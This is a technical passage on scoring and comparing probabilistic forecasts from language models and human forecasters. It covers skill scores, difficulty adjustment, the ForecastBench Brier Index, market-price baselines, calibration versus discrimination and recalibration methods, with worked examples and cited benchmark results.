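Even a strictly proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. A prize for first place can make risky answers worthwhile. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximize the chance of winning.

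### Why a raw score depends on the questions

The market price had a Brier score of 0.187 on 1,367 events in the benchmark Prophet Arena, according to Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. On 3,175 market questions in ForecastBench, Dominus finds a score of 0.077. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so most of the uncertainty about them has gone before anyone makes a forecast. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the markets behind ForecastBench are more than twice as good.

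The p(1 − p) term explains this. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability averages a score of 0.25 on fair coin flips and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. In Murphy's data, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance.

Skipping hard questions therefore improves a forecaster's average score. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that if a forecaster's average Brier score is p(1 − p), any question with a true probability between p and 1 − p is expected to worsen the average, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. To protect an average of 0.09, a forecaster should skip all questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%, which are usually the ones people most want help with.

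A fixed set of questions prevents such selection, but its mix still determines which skills count. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 questions about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores about 0.149 on average. One who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on the other questions scores 0.125. A third gives the base rate for the rare events but modestly improves the score on the 50% questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10, which is better than the forecaster who predicted every rare event perfectly.

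The difference is smaller under log loss. The forecaster who is better on coin flips would get the Brier score of 0.15 by giving about 61% to the correct side each time. In that case the average log losses are almost equal, at 0.344 for this forecaster and 0.347 for the one who predicts rare events perfectly. Neither score reflects the consequences of the events. If the rare events are wars and the coin flips are football matches, a user may prefer the forecaster whose average is worse on both scores.

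### Skill scores

A skill score measures how much of the possible improvement over a reference forecast the forecaster achieved. *Kairosis* (2024) gives a general formula:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A perfect Brier score is 0, so the skill score is 1 − (Brier score / reference Brier score). A skill score of 0 means no improvement over the reference, and 1 means perfect forecasts. If 20% of events happen, always answering 20% gives a Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who scores 0.12 on those events has a skill score of 25% against this base rate, but 52% against always answering 50%. Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%, but they measured improvement over always answering 50%, which is easy to beat.

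The base rate should come from earlier events or similar cases. If the researcher calculates it from the outcomes of the test questions, the baseline contains information that no forecaster had.

A skill score for the whole set does not remove the imbalance in Paleka and colleagues' example, but separate scores for each group reveal it.

| Forecaster | Coin flips: Brier (skill) | Rare events: Brier (skill) | All questions: Brier (skill) |
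|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 (0%) | 0 (100%) | 0.125 (16%) |
| Better on coin flips | 0.15 (40%) | 0.0475 (0%) | 0.099 (34%) |

Averaging the two groups' skill scores would reverse the ranking, giving 50% to the forecaster who is perfect on rare events and 20% to the other. Averaging is a choice about which questions matter, and it makes the result noisier. With 50 rare events, each with a 5% chance of happening, the reference score is 0.02 if one happens and 0.09 if five do, so that group's skill score can change a great deal by luck.

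Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) show in *ForecastBench-Sim* how much the choice of reference can change how accurate a model appears. They asked 24 models about the future of simulated worlds, and replayed each world 1,000 times from the same moment with different random events. The share of replays in which an event happened gave an estimate of its true probability, p. They could therefore calculate the penalty (q − p)² for a forecast q without relying on a single outcome, which depends partly on chance.

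On questions about a city-building game whose true probabilities were between 5% and 95%, 23 of the 24 models beat a constant answer of 50%, but only 17 beat a base rate taken from other cities. In a strategy game about competing civilizations, no model beat the base rate, which had a penalty of 0.074 against 0.103 for the best model. This base rate had an advantage because it came from other games that had run to the end, while the models saw only a report on the early part of one game, and civilizations grow much larger later in the game.

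Lee and colleagues also compared the models with a constant forecast of 5% on rare events. In the city-building game, every model overestimated the probability of these events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% when the true average was 1.5%, and none did better than the constant. The overestimation is a real failing, but this comparison exaggerates it, because the researchers had selected events with a probability of at most 5%, and the constant used that information while the models did not have it. Sixteen models did better than the ordinary base rate.

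### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus converts the logarithmic score into a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with 50%, and a Peer score, which compares it with the other forecasts on the same question. For a yes/no question, with q now the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, the formulas are:

- Baseline score: 100 × (ln q − ln 0.5) / ln 2
- Peer score: 100 × (ln q − the average of ln qᵢ over the other forecasters)

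Suppose three bots give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. Their Peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. The scores on each question add up to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score, as it would with raw scores.

With only one opponent, the Peer score becomes a head-to-head score, 100 × (ln q − ln r), where q and r are the probabilities that the forecaster and the opponent gave to the actual outcome. An average score of 1 means the forecaster typically gave actual outcomes a probability about 1% higher than the opponent did in relative terms, such as 50.5% instead of 50%.

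A Peer score depends on who else takes part. If twenty poor bots join a tournament, the good bots' Peer scores rise even though their forecasts are no better. A score of +10 in one season may therefore represent less skill than +5 in another. Metaculus's model leaderboard instead uses a fixed reference point, with GPT-4o's skill set at 0, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results and other work. Head-to-head scores also don't depend on who else takes part, but they can compare only two forecasters who answered the same questions.

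### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench has to compare forecasters who answered different questions, sometimes years apart. Its difficulty-adjusted Brier score subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and then adds back the average difficulty:

adjusted score = (q − o)² − γ + C

Here γ is the question's difficulty and C is the average difficulty across the question pool. On the Tournament leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 90% and the event did not happen, γ is 0.81, and a forecaster who also gave 90% scores C.

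Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model. This model treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and an error, and finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. Suppose forecaster A averages 0.10 on the spring questions and 0.20 on the autumn questions, while forecaster B answers only the autumn questions and averages 0.18. The autumn questions appear to be harder by 0.10, so B would be expected to score about 0.08 on the spring questions. B is therefore rated better than A, even though its raw average is worse than A's average of 0.15.

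The estimate relies on forecasters who answered questions from more than one set. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so other models had to link their question sets. The method also assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score.

According to Dominus, the institute tested the adjustment in simulations where it knew the forecasters' true ranking. The adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score, 0.78 for a Brier skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. This is good evidence that some adjustment is better than none, although the results may differ on real questions.

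Dominus's own check on real data suggests the adjustment for market questions is too strong. When the market's Brier score on a question rises by 1 unit, the average forecaster's score rises by only about 0.67. Subtracting the market's full score therefore gives the average forecaster too much credit on questions where the market scored poorly.

When all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score cannot change their ranking, because it takes the same amount from everyone. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirms this in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The adjustment then only sets the market's score as a useful zero point.

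### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, perfect foresight gives 100, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome every time gives 0. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70, which is what a forecaster would get by assigning 70% to the actual outcome of every question. An index of 70 does not mean that 70% of the answers were right.

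The index is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues originally described it that way because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the mistake after a reader objected. With only one question, the index is 100 × (1 − |q − o|). If the event has a 70% chance, an honest answer of 70% gives an expected index of 58, while an exaggerated answer of 100% gives 70. With many questions, one answer changes the average squared error only slightly, and the square root is almost linear over so small a change. Murphy notes that the index approaches a proper score as the number of questions grows.

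A lower Brier score always gives a higher index, so the two measures rank forecasters identically on a single set of questions. The rankings can differ when two indices are averaged. Suppose forecaster A has Brier scores of 0.04 on market questions and 0.16 on dataset questions, while forecaster B has 0.09 and 0.10. B has the better average Brier score (0.095 against 0.10), but A has the better average index (70 against 69.2). ForecastBench's published figures are consistent with the safer method of averaging the Brier scores before converting the result to an index. In April 2026 the superforecasters had 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions, with an overall index of 70.9. A simple average of the two indices would have been 72.1. Murphy's comparisons of BLF with other systems do average the indices, so their overall figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

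The index also changes over time, as Dominus shows for the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. That difference has stayed essentially fixed, but the index changes because the institute adds the average difficulty C to the difference before taking the square root, and C changes as more questions resolve.

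| Date in 2026 | Average difficulty C | Index of the market price | Superforecasters' index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | 0.056 | 76.31 | 80.3 | 3.99 |
| 10 August | 0.077 | 72.26 | 75.6 | 3.34 |

The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points although none of their forecasts changed. The average difficulty of the pool had risen by 36.9%, and even their lead over the market looked smaller. Dominus calculated the earlier values of C from the published index, but the August value also agrees with the institute's difficulty figures.

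In April, Good Judgment cited the superforecasters' index of 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. Both figures were correct then, but comparing that 80.3 with a model's index from August would be a mistake. The drift does not affect how forecasters rank on any one day, because everyone's index uses the same C.

### The market price as a baseline

A market price is a forecast that anyone can copy, and often a good one. In 2023, Metaculus acknowledged that anyone who always copied its community's forecast would earn a high Baseline score. Metaculus hides that forecast at the start of many tournament questions. ForecastBench instead includes the market price in the prompts for its Tournament leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

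*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) argues that it is unfair to compare a model that has no access to news with a market's final price, because traders keep learning until the question resolves. It instead uses the last price before the model's training cut-off. If nobody had traded by then, it uses the market's starting probability. This is 50% by default, which makes the human baseline too easy to beat.

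Like the data-series values, the market prices in ForecastBench's prompts are ten days old when forecasts are due. On the 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price had 0.0767. From this difference, Dominus calculates that a forecaster who copied the prompt's price on every question would have had a Brier Index of 70.93 in August 2026. Copying the due-date price would have given 72.26. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than 70.93.

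Dominus then tested the entries individually, using 423,396 resolved market forecasts from 33 rounds. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, the analysis redrew the entry's questions at random 2,000 times to estimate how much its average difference from the market could vary by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market, the count given earlier, and none were significantly better.

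These 442 entries scored worse than the price from the due date, which is more accurate than the price they were shown in the prompt. Dominus describes them as worse than the price they were shown, but some may have matched or beaten it, since copying it would lose to the due-date price by about 0.008 on average. The institute considers the due-date price a fair standard because Tournament entries could look it up. The entries also go back to 2024, so the count includes many models that developers have since replaced.

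Two entries were better than the market before the correction: a system from the company Cassi AI, by 0.0220, and the superforecasters' median forecast, by 0.0173. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. Dominus nevertheless takes both results seriously, because other people had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were a planned comparison from the start. The institute had highlighted Cassi in the July post that claimed likely parity with superforecasters. It did so because Cassi had scored well on largely the same questions, so Cassi's result still benefits from selection.

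ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. Across 30 runs with 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts, adding the price raised the index by a median of 15.66 points, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. The typical index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The models would have scored higher still by returning the price unchanged, so on balance their adjustments to it lowered their scores.

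Dominus lists several limits to the analysis:

- A forecast close to the market price does not prove copying. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, and a system could reach a similar number through its own research.
- The experiment with and without the price covers only ForecastBench's own models, which may use a price less well than the best outside systems do.
- The figures of 70.93 and 72.26 assume a representative sample of market questions, and they change whenever C does.
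- The average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so the mix of questions affects the comparison. Correcting for this changes the superforecasters' result by only 0.0006, but the correction relies on a few broad price bands and on a debatable choice of comparison group.

A forecaster who scores worse than the market can still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, tested for this by predicting outcomes from the price alone and then from the price and the forecast together. Adding a leading model's forecast improved the average log loss by only about 0.001, after a correction for the improvement that any extra variable would produce by chance. Adding a superforecaster's forecast improved it by about 0.09, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcomes a probability about 9%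 higher in relative terms. The superforecaster figure comes from only 23 people, who each answered about 28 questions in a single round. Outside systems that did their own research averaged an improvement of 0.004, but that small advantage almost disappeared when their best round was excluded.

Murphy extends the baseline to all of ForecastBench, using the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions, with no language model. On 400 questions from autumn 2025, this method had an average index of 69.9. BLF did statistically significantly better, by 3.4 points, but the systems from Cassi, xAI and Lightning Rod Labs did not. BLF had a clear lead only on dataset questions, where it was 4.5 points better. Its 2.3-point lead on market questions could be due to chance.

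## Separating calibration from discrimination

Poor calibration and poor discrimination both worsen the Brier score. A user can correct poor calibration with a formula fitted to past forecasts, but better discrimination requires more information or better reasoning. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy who developed BLF) published a formula that splits the Brier score into parts, which lets users measure the two problems separately.

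### Murphy's decomposition

Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts and uses only three different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All | 100 | 46 | 46% |

The model's Brier score is 0.186. Murphy's formula is:

Brier score = reliability term − resolution term + uncertainty term

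To calculate the terms, we group the forecasts by stated probability. For group k, let wₖ be its share of all forecasts, pₖ the stated probability and oₖ the observed rate. Let o be the observed rate over all questions, which is 46% here.

| Term | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | sum of wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² | 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.010 |
| Resolution | sum of wₖ(oₖ − o)² | 0.4 × 0.31² + 0.2 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.29² = 0.0724 |
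| Uncertainty | o(1 − o) | 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.2484 |

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. In the example, the 90% group contributes 0.009 of the 0.010. The resolution term measures how far the groups' observed rates lie from the overall rate. A higher value is better, so the formula subtracts it. The uncertainty term is the Brier score for always answering 46%. It depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for all forecasters who answer the same questions.

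The formula comes from splitting the average squared error within each group into two parts, (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). The first part is the group's miscalibration, and the second is the error that would remain if the group's stated probability equaled its observed rate. Averaging the second part over all groups gives the uncertainty term minus the resolution term.

If the model had forecast 15%, 50% and 75% instead of 10%, 50% and 90%, its reliability term would have been zero and its Brier score 0.176. No other three forecasts would have given these groups a lower score on these outcomes, so the model could have scored below 0.176 only by sorting the events into different groups.

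The formula is exact only if all forecasts in a group are the same. When a forecaster uses many different probabilities, the analyst has to group similar ones into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and the terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. The difference is usually small. In the biology test by Igoe and colleagues, the three terms for GPT-5.6 add up to 0.290 with ten bins, and its Brier score was 0.288.

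### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination without using groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counted as half. In the example, 46 events happened and 54 did not, which makes 2,484 pairs. The event that happened has the higher probability in 1,660 pairs, the same probability in 604 and the lower one in 220. AUROC is therefore (1,660 + 302) / 2,484, or 0.79. It ranges from 0.5 for a forecaster with no discrimination to 1 for one with perfect discrimination.

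Only the order of the forecasts affects AUROC. Replacing the forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% with the observed rates leaves it at 0.79, as does replacing them with 1%, 2% and 3%. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence of good calibration.

The resolution term and AUROC usually rank forecasters the same way on discrimination, but they can give opposite results. A forecaster who gives 0% to every event that happens and 100% to every event that does not has an AUROC of 0 but the highest possible resolution term, because the two groups of forecasts have observed rates of 100% and 0%. The resolution term measures only whether the groups' observed rates differ, and these forecasts would be very useful to anyone who knew to reverse them.

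A high AUROC can also come from mixing different types of question. In the earlier example of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate, a forecaster who gives 50% to every coin flip and 5% to every rare event will have an AUROC of about 0.78, almost the same as the model above. Yet this forecaster can't distinguish one coin flip from another or one rare event from another, so the AUROC for each type alone would be 0.5.

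Reporting AUROC to two decimal places also overstates its precision. With 100 unrelated questions, the 0.79 in the example has a standard error of about 0.04, so the model's long-run AUROC could plausibly be between about 0.70 and 0.88.

### Calibration curves and calibration error

A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, plots the observed rate in each group against the stated probability. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, all points lie on the diagonal. The example has points at (10%, 15%), (50%, 50%) and (90%, 75%), so its curve is flatter than the diagonal, which usually happens when a forecaster's probabilities are too extreme. The curve is steeper than the diagonal if the probabilities are too close to 50%, and lies above it if they are too low throughout.

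Researchers use "overconfident" and "underconfident" for more than one of these patterns. Igoe and colleagues call models underconfident when their probabilities are too low, while other researchers use the word for probabilities too close to 50%. A forecaster who gives 5% to events that happen half the time is underconfident in the first sense and overconfident in the second, so it is safer to look at the curve than to rely on either word.

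Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve in one number, the average distance between stated probability and observed rate, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.08. ECE resembles the reliability term but averages the distances instead of their squares, so large errors count for less.

ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. If the analyst put all 100 forecasts in one bin, the average forecast would be 50% and the observed rate 46%, so ECE would be only 0.04. The low forecasts are too low and the high ones too high, so the errors partly cancel. If the model had instead given 100 slightly different probabilities close to 10%, 50% and 90%, and each bin were narrow enough to hold only one forecast, every observed rate would be 0% or 100% and ECE would be about 0.31. The forecasts are practically as good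 in all three cases.

The rule for assigning forecasts that fall on a bin edge matters too, especially for language models, which often answer in round numbers. Igoe and colleagues put a forecast of exactly 10% in the 0–10% bin, but other software might put it in the 10–20% bin. If a model often forecasts 10%, this choice moves many of its forecasts from one bin to the other.

Some measures don't use fixed bins. For each forecast, Igoe and colleagues estimate the observed rate as a weighted average of all outcomes, giving the most weight to questions with similar forecasts. They then average the distances between these estimates and the forecasts. This avoids sudden jumps at bin edges, but the analyst must still choose how quickly the weights fall as forecasts become less similar. If the weights fall very slowly, errors cancel as they do in one large bin. If the weights fall very quickly,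 each estimate depends on only a few outcomes.

### How much of a calibration error is luck

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would rarely have a reliability term of exactly zero. If 40 unrelated events each have a 90% chance, the number that happen will usually be a little above or below 36. The reliability term squares these deviations, so they add up instead of canceling.

The expected size of this effect is easy to calculate. A group of nₖ forecasts with true probability pₖ adds pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ on average, weighted by nₖ/N, where N is the total number of forecasts. The group size cancels, which leaves:

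expected reliability term = sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) / N

A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the three groups in the example would have an average reliability term of (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09) / 100, or 0.0043. The model's reliability term of 0.010 is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks. ECE has the same bias. The same forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.05, compared with the model's 0.08.

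Looking at each group separately is more informative. If the 90% forecasts were right, the observed rate in that group would have a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40), or 4.7 percentage points. The actual rate is 15 points below 90%, or about three standard errors, and a rate at least that low would occur only about once in 200 times. The 10% group has the same standard error, and its rate is 5 points above 10%. If those forecasts were right, six or more of the 40 events would happen about one time in five. So there is good evidence that the model's 90% forecasts are too high, but hardly any that its 10% forecasts are too low.

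These calculations assume unrelated outcomes, and luck plays a larger part when outcomes depend on one another. Checking more groups also makes a large error in at least one of them more likely by chance. With ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has more than a one-in-three chance of being more than two standard errors off in at least one.

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the expected reliability term rises with the number of groups and falls with the number of forecasts. With ten groups and 2,000 forecasts, it can't exceed about 0.00125, so a measured value of 0.08 is nearly all real miscalibration. The bias still matters for forecasters that are almost perfectly calibrated. In the test by Igoe and colleagues, a constant forecast of 50% had a calibration error of zero because half the hypotheses were true. When they redrew the questions at random to estimate the uncertainty,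 the 95% interval was 0.003 to 0.019, which excludes the measured value. Each redrawn set had slightly more or fewer true hypotheses than false ones, which could only increase the error.

### Why calibration alone proves little

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the less informed forecaster is better calibrated. A conclave of 100 cardinals will elect one of them pope, and two forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of being elected. One gives everyone 1%. The other gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since one event in 100 happened. The second is miscalibrated because one of the five cardinals given 10% was elected (20%) and none of those given 0.5% was.

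| Forecaster | Reliability term | Resolution term | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 10% for front-runners | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 | 0.98 |

The second forecaster has a better Brier score because it gains far more from discrimination than it loses from miscalibration. Someone who ranked the two by calibration alone would choose the first, which has the worse score.

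The example makes calibration look like a somewhat worse measure than it is, because it covers only one conclave. The observed rate among the five front-runners can then only be 0% or 20%, so a forecast of 10% for each of them can't match it. If one of the five front-runners won in half of all conclaves, the 10% would be exactly right in the long run. The forecaster who says 1% for everyone looks perfectly calibrated after every conclave, because exactly one of the 100 is always elected. Paleka and colleagues note that something similar happens with unrelated questions. They recommend reporting calibration together with the Brier and logarithmic scores.

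Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing any meteorology, which is a further reason for caution. One way is to record how often it has rained after each forecast. If 40% has been too low and 50% too high, the forecaster chooses between the two at random. The randomness protects against the worst case, in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. In that case, a forecaster whose next forecast was predictable could never become calibrated.

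Such a method corrects its own past errors and needs no other information about the weather. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) argues that a forecaster's expertise lies in how it sorts events into groups. The paper measures this with a refinement score, which is Murphy's uncertainty term minus his resolution term. In the worked example, the score is 0.176. The forecaster without knowledge can bring its reliability term close to zero, but that doesn't guarantee a good refinement score.

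Calibeating means taking another forecaster's predictions and achieving a Brier score at least as good as that forecaster's refinement score. A very simple procedure is guaranteed to do this in the long run, for any sequence of outcomes. It replaces each forecast with how often events have happened so far after that same forecast. If the model's forecast in the example is 90% again, the procedure gives 75%. This keeps the model's grouping of events but changes the probability given to each group. The first few corrections in each group will depend mostly on luck.

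Calibration is therefore easier to add than expertise, so a good refinement score or AUROC is stronger evidence of forecasting ability than good calibration is. Calibration still matters to users who act on the stated probabilities directly. Foster and Hart prove that when the scoring rule reflects the user's gains and losses, the reliability term equals the user's regret, which is how much more the user would have gained by knowing how often events actually followed each stated probability and choosing the best fixed action for it. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the user loses nothing by taking each probability at face value.

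### Evidence from scientific hypotheses

The biology test by Igoe and colleagues shows most clearly why the two abilities need separate measurements. The researchers tested models on 6,000 hypotheses, chosen so that half were true. There were 2,000 from each of three fields: the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that particular cancer cells need to grow, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. For each hypothesis, the model read two to 16 experimental results and gave a probability.

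| Forecaster | Brier score | Reliability term | Resolution term | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3, as released, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3, trained to state a probability, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3, trained with a single-number output | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.82 |

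GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three times out of four, but their reliability terms made their Brier scores worse than the constant's. Without those terms, GPT-5.6 would have scored about 0.207 and Opus 5 about 0.200, well ahead of the constant and not far behind the trained versions of Qwen3. A reader who saw only the Brier scores would wrongly conclude that the two leading models' forecasts made no use of the evidence.

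The models' probabilities were too low on average. This may be because they correctly expected most hypotheses in two of the fields to be false. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug data and about 10% in the cancer-gene data are positive, but the test had equal numbers of true and false hypotheses. The third field fits this explanation. Its data come from a catalog of published findings, where positive results are plentiful, and Opus 5 scored 0.202 there, better than the constant. But the explanation is probably incomplete, because telling the models to start from a 50% chance improved calibration only modestly and made discrimination worse.

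Training on a strictly proper score improved both calibration and discrimination, but mainly the calibration gain carried over to a new field. When the researchers trained the single-number version on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in the reliability term that training on all three fields had given, and almost none of the improvement in the resolution term. The model had learned roughly how high its probabilities should be, but not how to judge hypotheses in an unfamiliar field. Calibration may have carried over because, in every field, half the hypotheses were true.

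Igoe and colleagues also checked whether models changed their probabilities by the right amount after each new experimental result. On the scale they used, 1 means the changes matched the outcomes on average, and lower values mean the changes were too large. Every model scored below 1. The released Qwen3, answering without reasoning, scored 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. The version trained to state a probability without reasoning scored 0.89. The single-number version had the best Brier score but scored only 0.41 on this scale. These figures probably exaggerate how much models that answer in text overreact, because their answers vary randomly from run to run, so some of the measured changes had nothing to do with the evidence.

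### Evidence from markets and football

Results on future events are harder to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) introduces KalshiBench and tests five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. Forty percent resolved yes, so always answering 40% would give a Brier score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.227 and an ECE of 0.120. The other four did worse, with Brier scores between 0.339 and 0.433. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, came last with an ECE of 0.395. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

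The figures for GPT-5.2 do not support this, because many of its numbers were apparently not probabilities of "yes". The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave 50% or more on 299 of the 300 questions. If these numbers had been probabilities of "yes", nearly all its answers would have been "yes" and about 40% would have been right, but 65% were right. It must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in "no", which the scoring treated as confidence in "yes". When its number was above 90%, about 72% of its answers were right, although only about 34% of the events happened.

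GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 80%, but 65% of its answers were right, so it was probably overconfident by about 15 percentage points, much less than the ECE suggests. The same confusion affects at least some answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. Evaluators can avoid it by asking for a single probability that the event will happen, and can easily detect it by checking whether a model's yes/no answers match its numbers.

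Nel reports Opus 4.5's stated probabilities and the observed rates in ten bins, which is enough to calculate Murphy's terms. The reliability term is about 0.020, the resolution term 0.034 and the uncertainty term 0.241. Chance alone would produce a reliability term of about 0.006, so most of the miscalibration is real. The miscalibration is clearest at the top of the scale, where Opus 4.5 gave 20 events an average probability of 95% and only 14 happened. Perfect calibration would have improved its Brier score only to about 0.207, so limited discrimination was a larger problem than miscalibration, the reverse of what the biology test shows for Opus 5.

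In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) found better calibration in forecasts of the 2026 men's football World Cup. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in all 104 matches. Varying the timing, the prompt and access to web search produced 8,736 forecasts. For the calibration curves, the researchers averaged the seven models' probabilities from the day before each match. The curves broadly followed the diagonal, with deviations in several places but no consistent bias. They show the calibration of the average, which can hide individual models' errors when some models are too high and others too low.

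The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast from 0 to 1. Schröder and colleagues ranked these ratings separately for each model and set of conditions, because one model's 0.7 may mean something different from another's. Forecasts with higher confidence ratings were better. From the lowest-rated to the highest-rated group, the share of matches in which the outcome the model considered most likely occurred rose from 49.8% to 73.1%, and the average Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423. (With three outcomes, this score is the sum of three squared errors and runs from 0 to 2. Giving each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667.) Some of this improvement would appear even if the ratings added nothing to the stated probabilities, since any good forecaster scores better on matches with a clear favorite and has reason to be more confident about them.

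Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, found no such pattern on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, where self-rated confidence was a poor guide to the size of a model's errors. The difference may come from the models, which were older, or from the questions, which were much less alike than football matches. Anyone using a confidence rating should check it on the kind of question they want to use it for.

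### Recalibration

Recalibration means correcting future probabilities with a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. The most common method is Platt scaling. It works with log odds, where the log odds of a probability q are ln(q / (1 − q)). The corrected probability q′ is given by:

ln(q′ / (1 − q′)) = a × ln(q / (1 − q)) + b

If a is below 1, the correction moves probabilities toward 50%, and if a is above 1, it moves them toward 0% and 100%. Changing b raises or lowers all of them. The fitted values of a and b are those that give the past forecasts the best logarithmic score. In the worked example they are about 0.64 and −0.23, which turn 10% into 16%, 50% into 44% and 90% into 76%. The Brier score improves from 0.186 to 0.177, almost as much as if the observed rates replaced the forecasts.

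Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as a is positive, so AUROC does not change.

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two quarters of its tournaments. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The improvement on yes/no questions exceeds 0.01, which FutureSearch considers a substantial difference between forecasting systems. Platt scaling has only two parameters and takes almost no computation.

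The correction has to be fitted on different questions from those used to test it. Fitting and testing on the same outcomes makes any forecaster look better, even a perfectly calibrated one, because the curve also fits chance variation in those outcomes. Suppose the true long-run rates in the worked example are 15%, 50% and 75%. Using these rates as the corrected forecasts would improve the Brier score by 0.010. If the rates were instead estimated from 100 past questions, the estimates would be off by several percentage points, and the average improvement on new questions would be less than half as large. Platt scaling limits this problem by estimating only two numbers, however many different probabilities the model uses.

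Dai and colleagues fitted the correction on 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Their version of Platt scaling applies the curve to the probability itself instead of its log odds. For Claude Sonnet 4, ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.034 and the Brier score improved by 0.017, close to Metaculus's figure, while AUROC stayed at 0.723.

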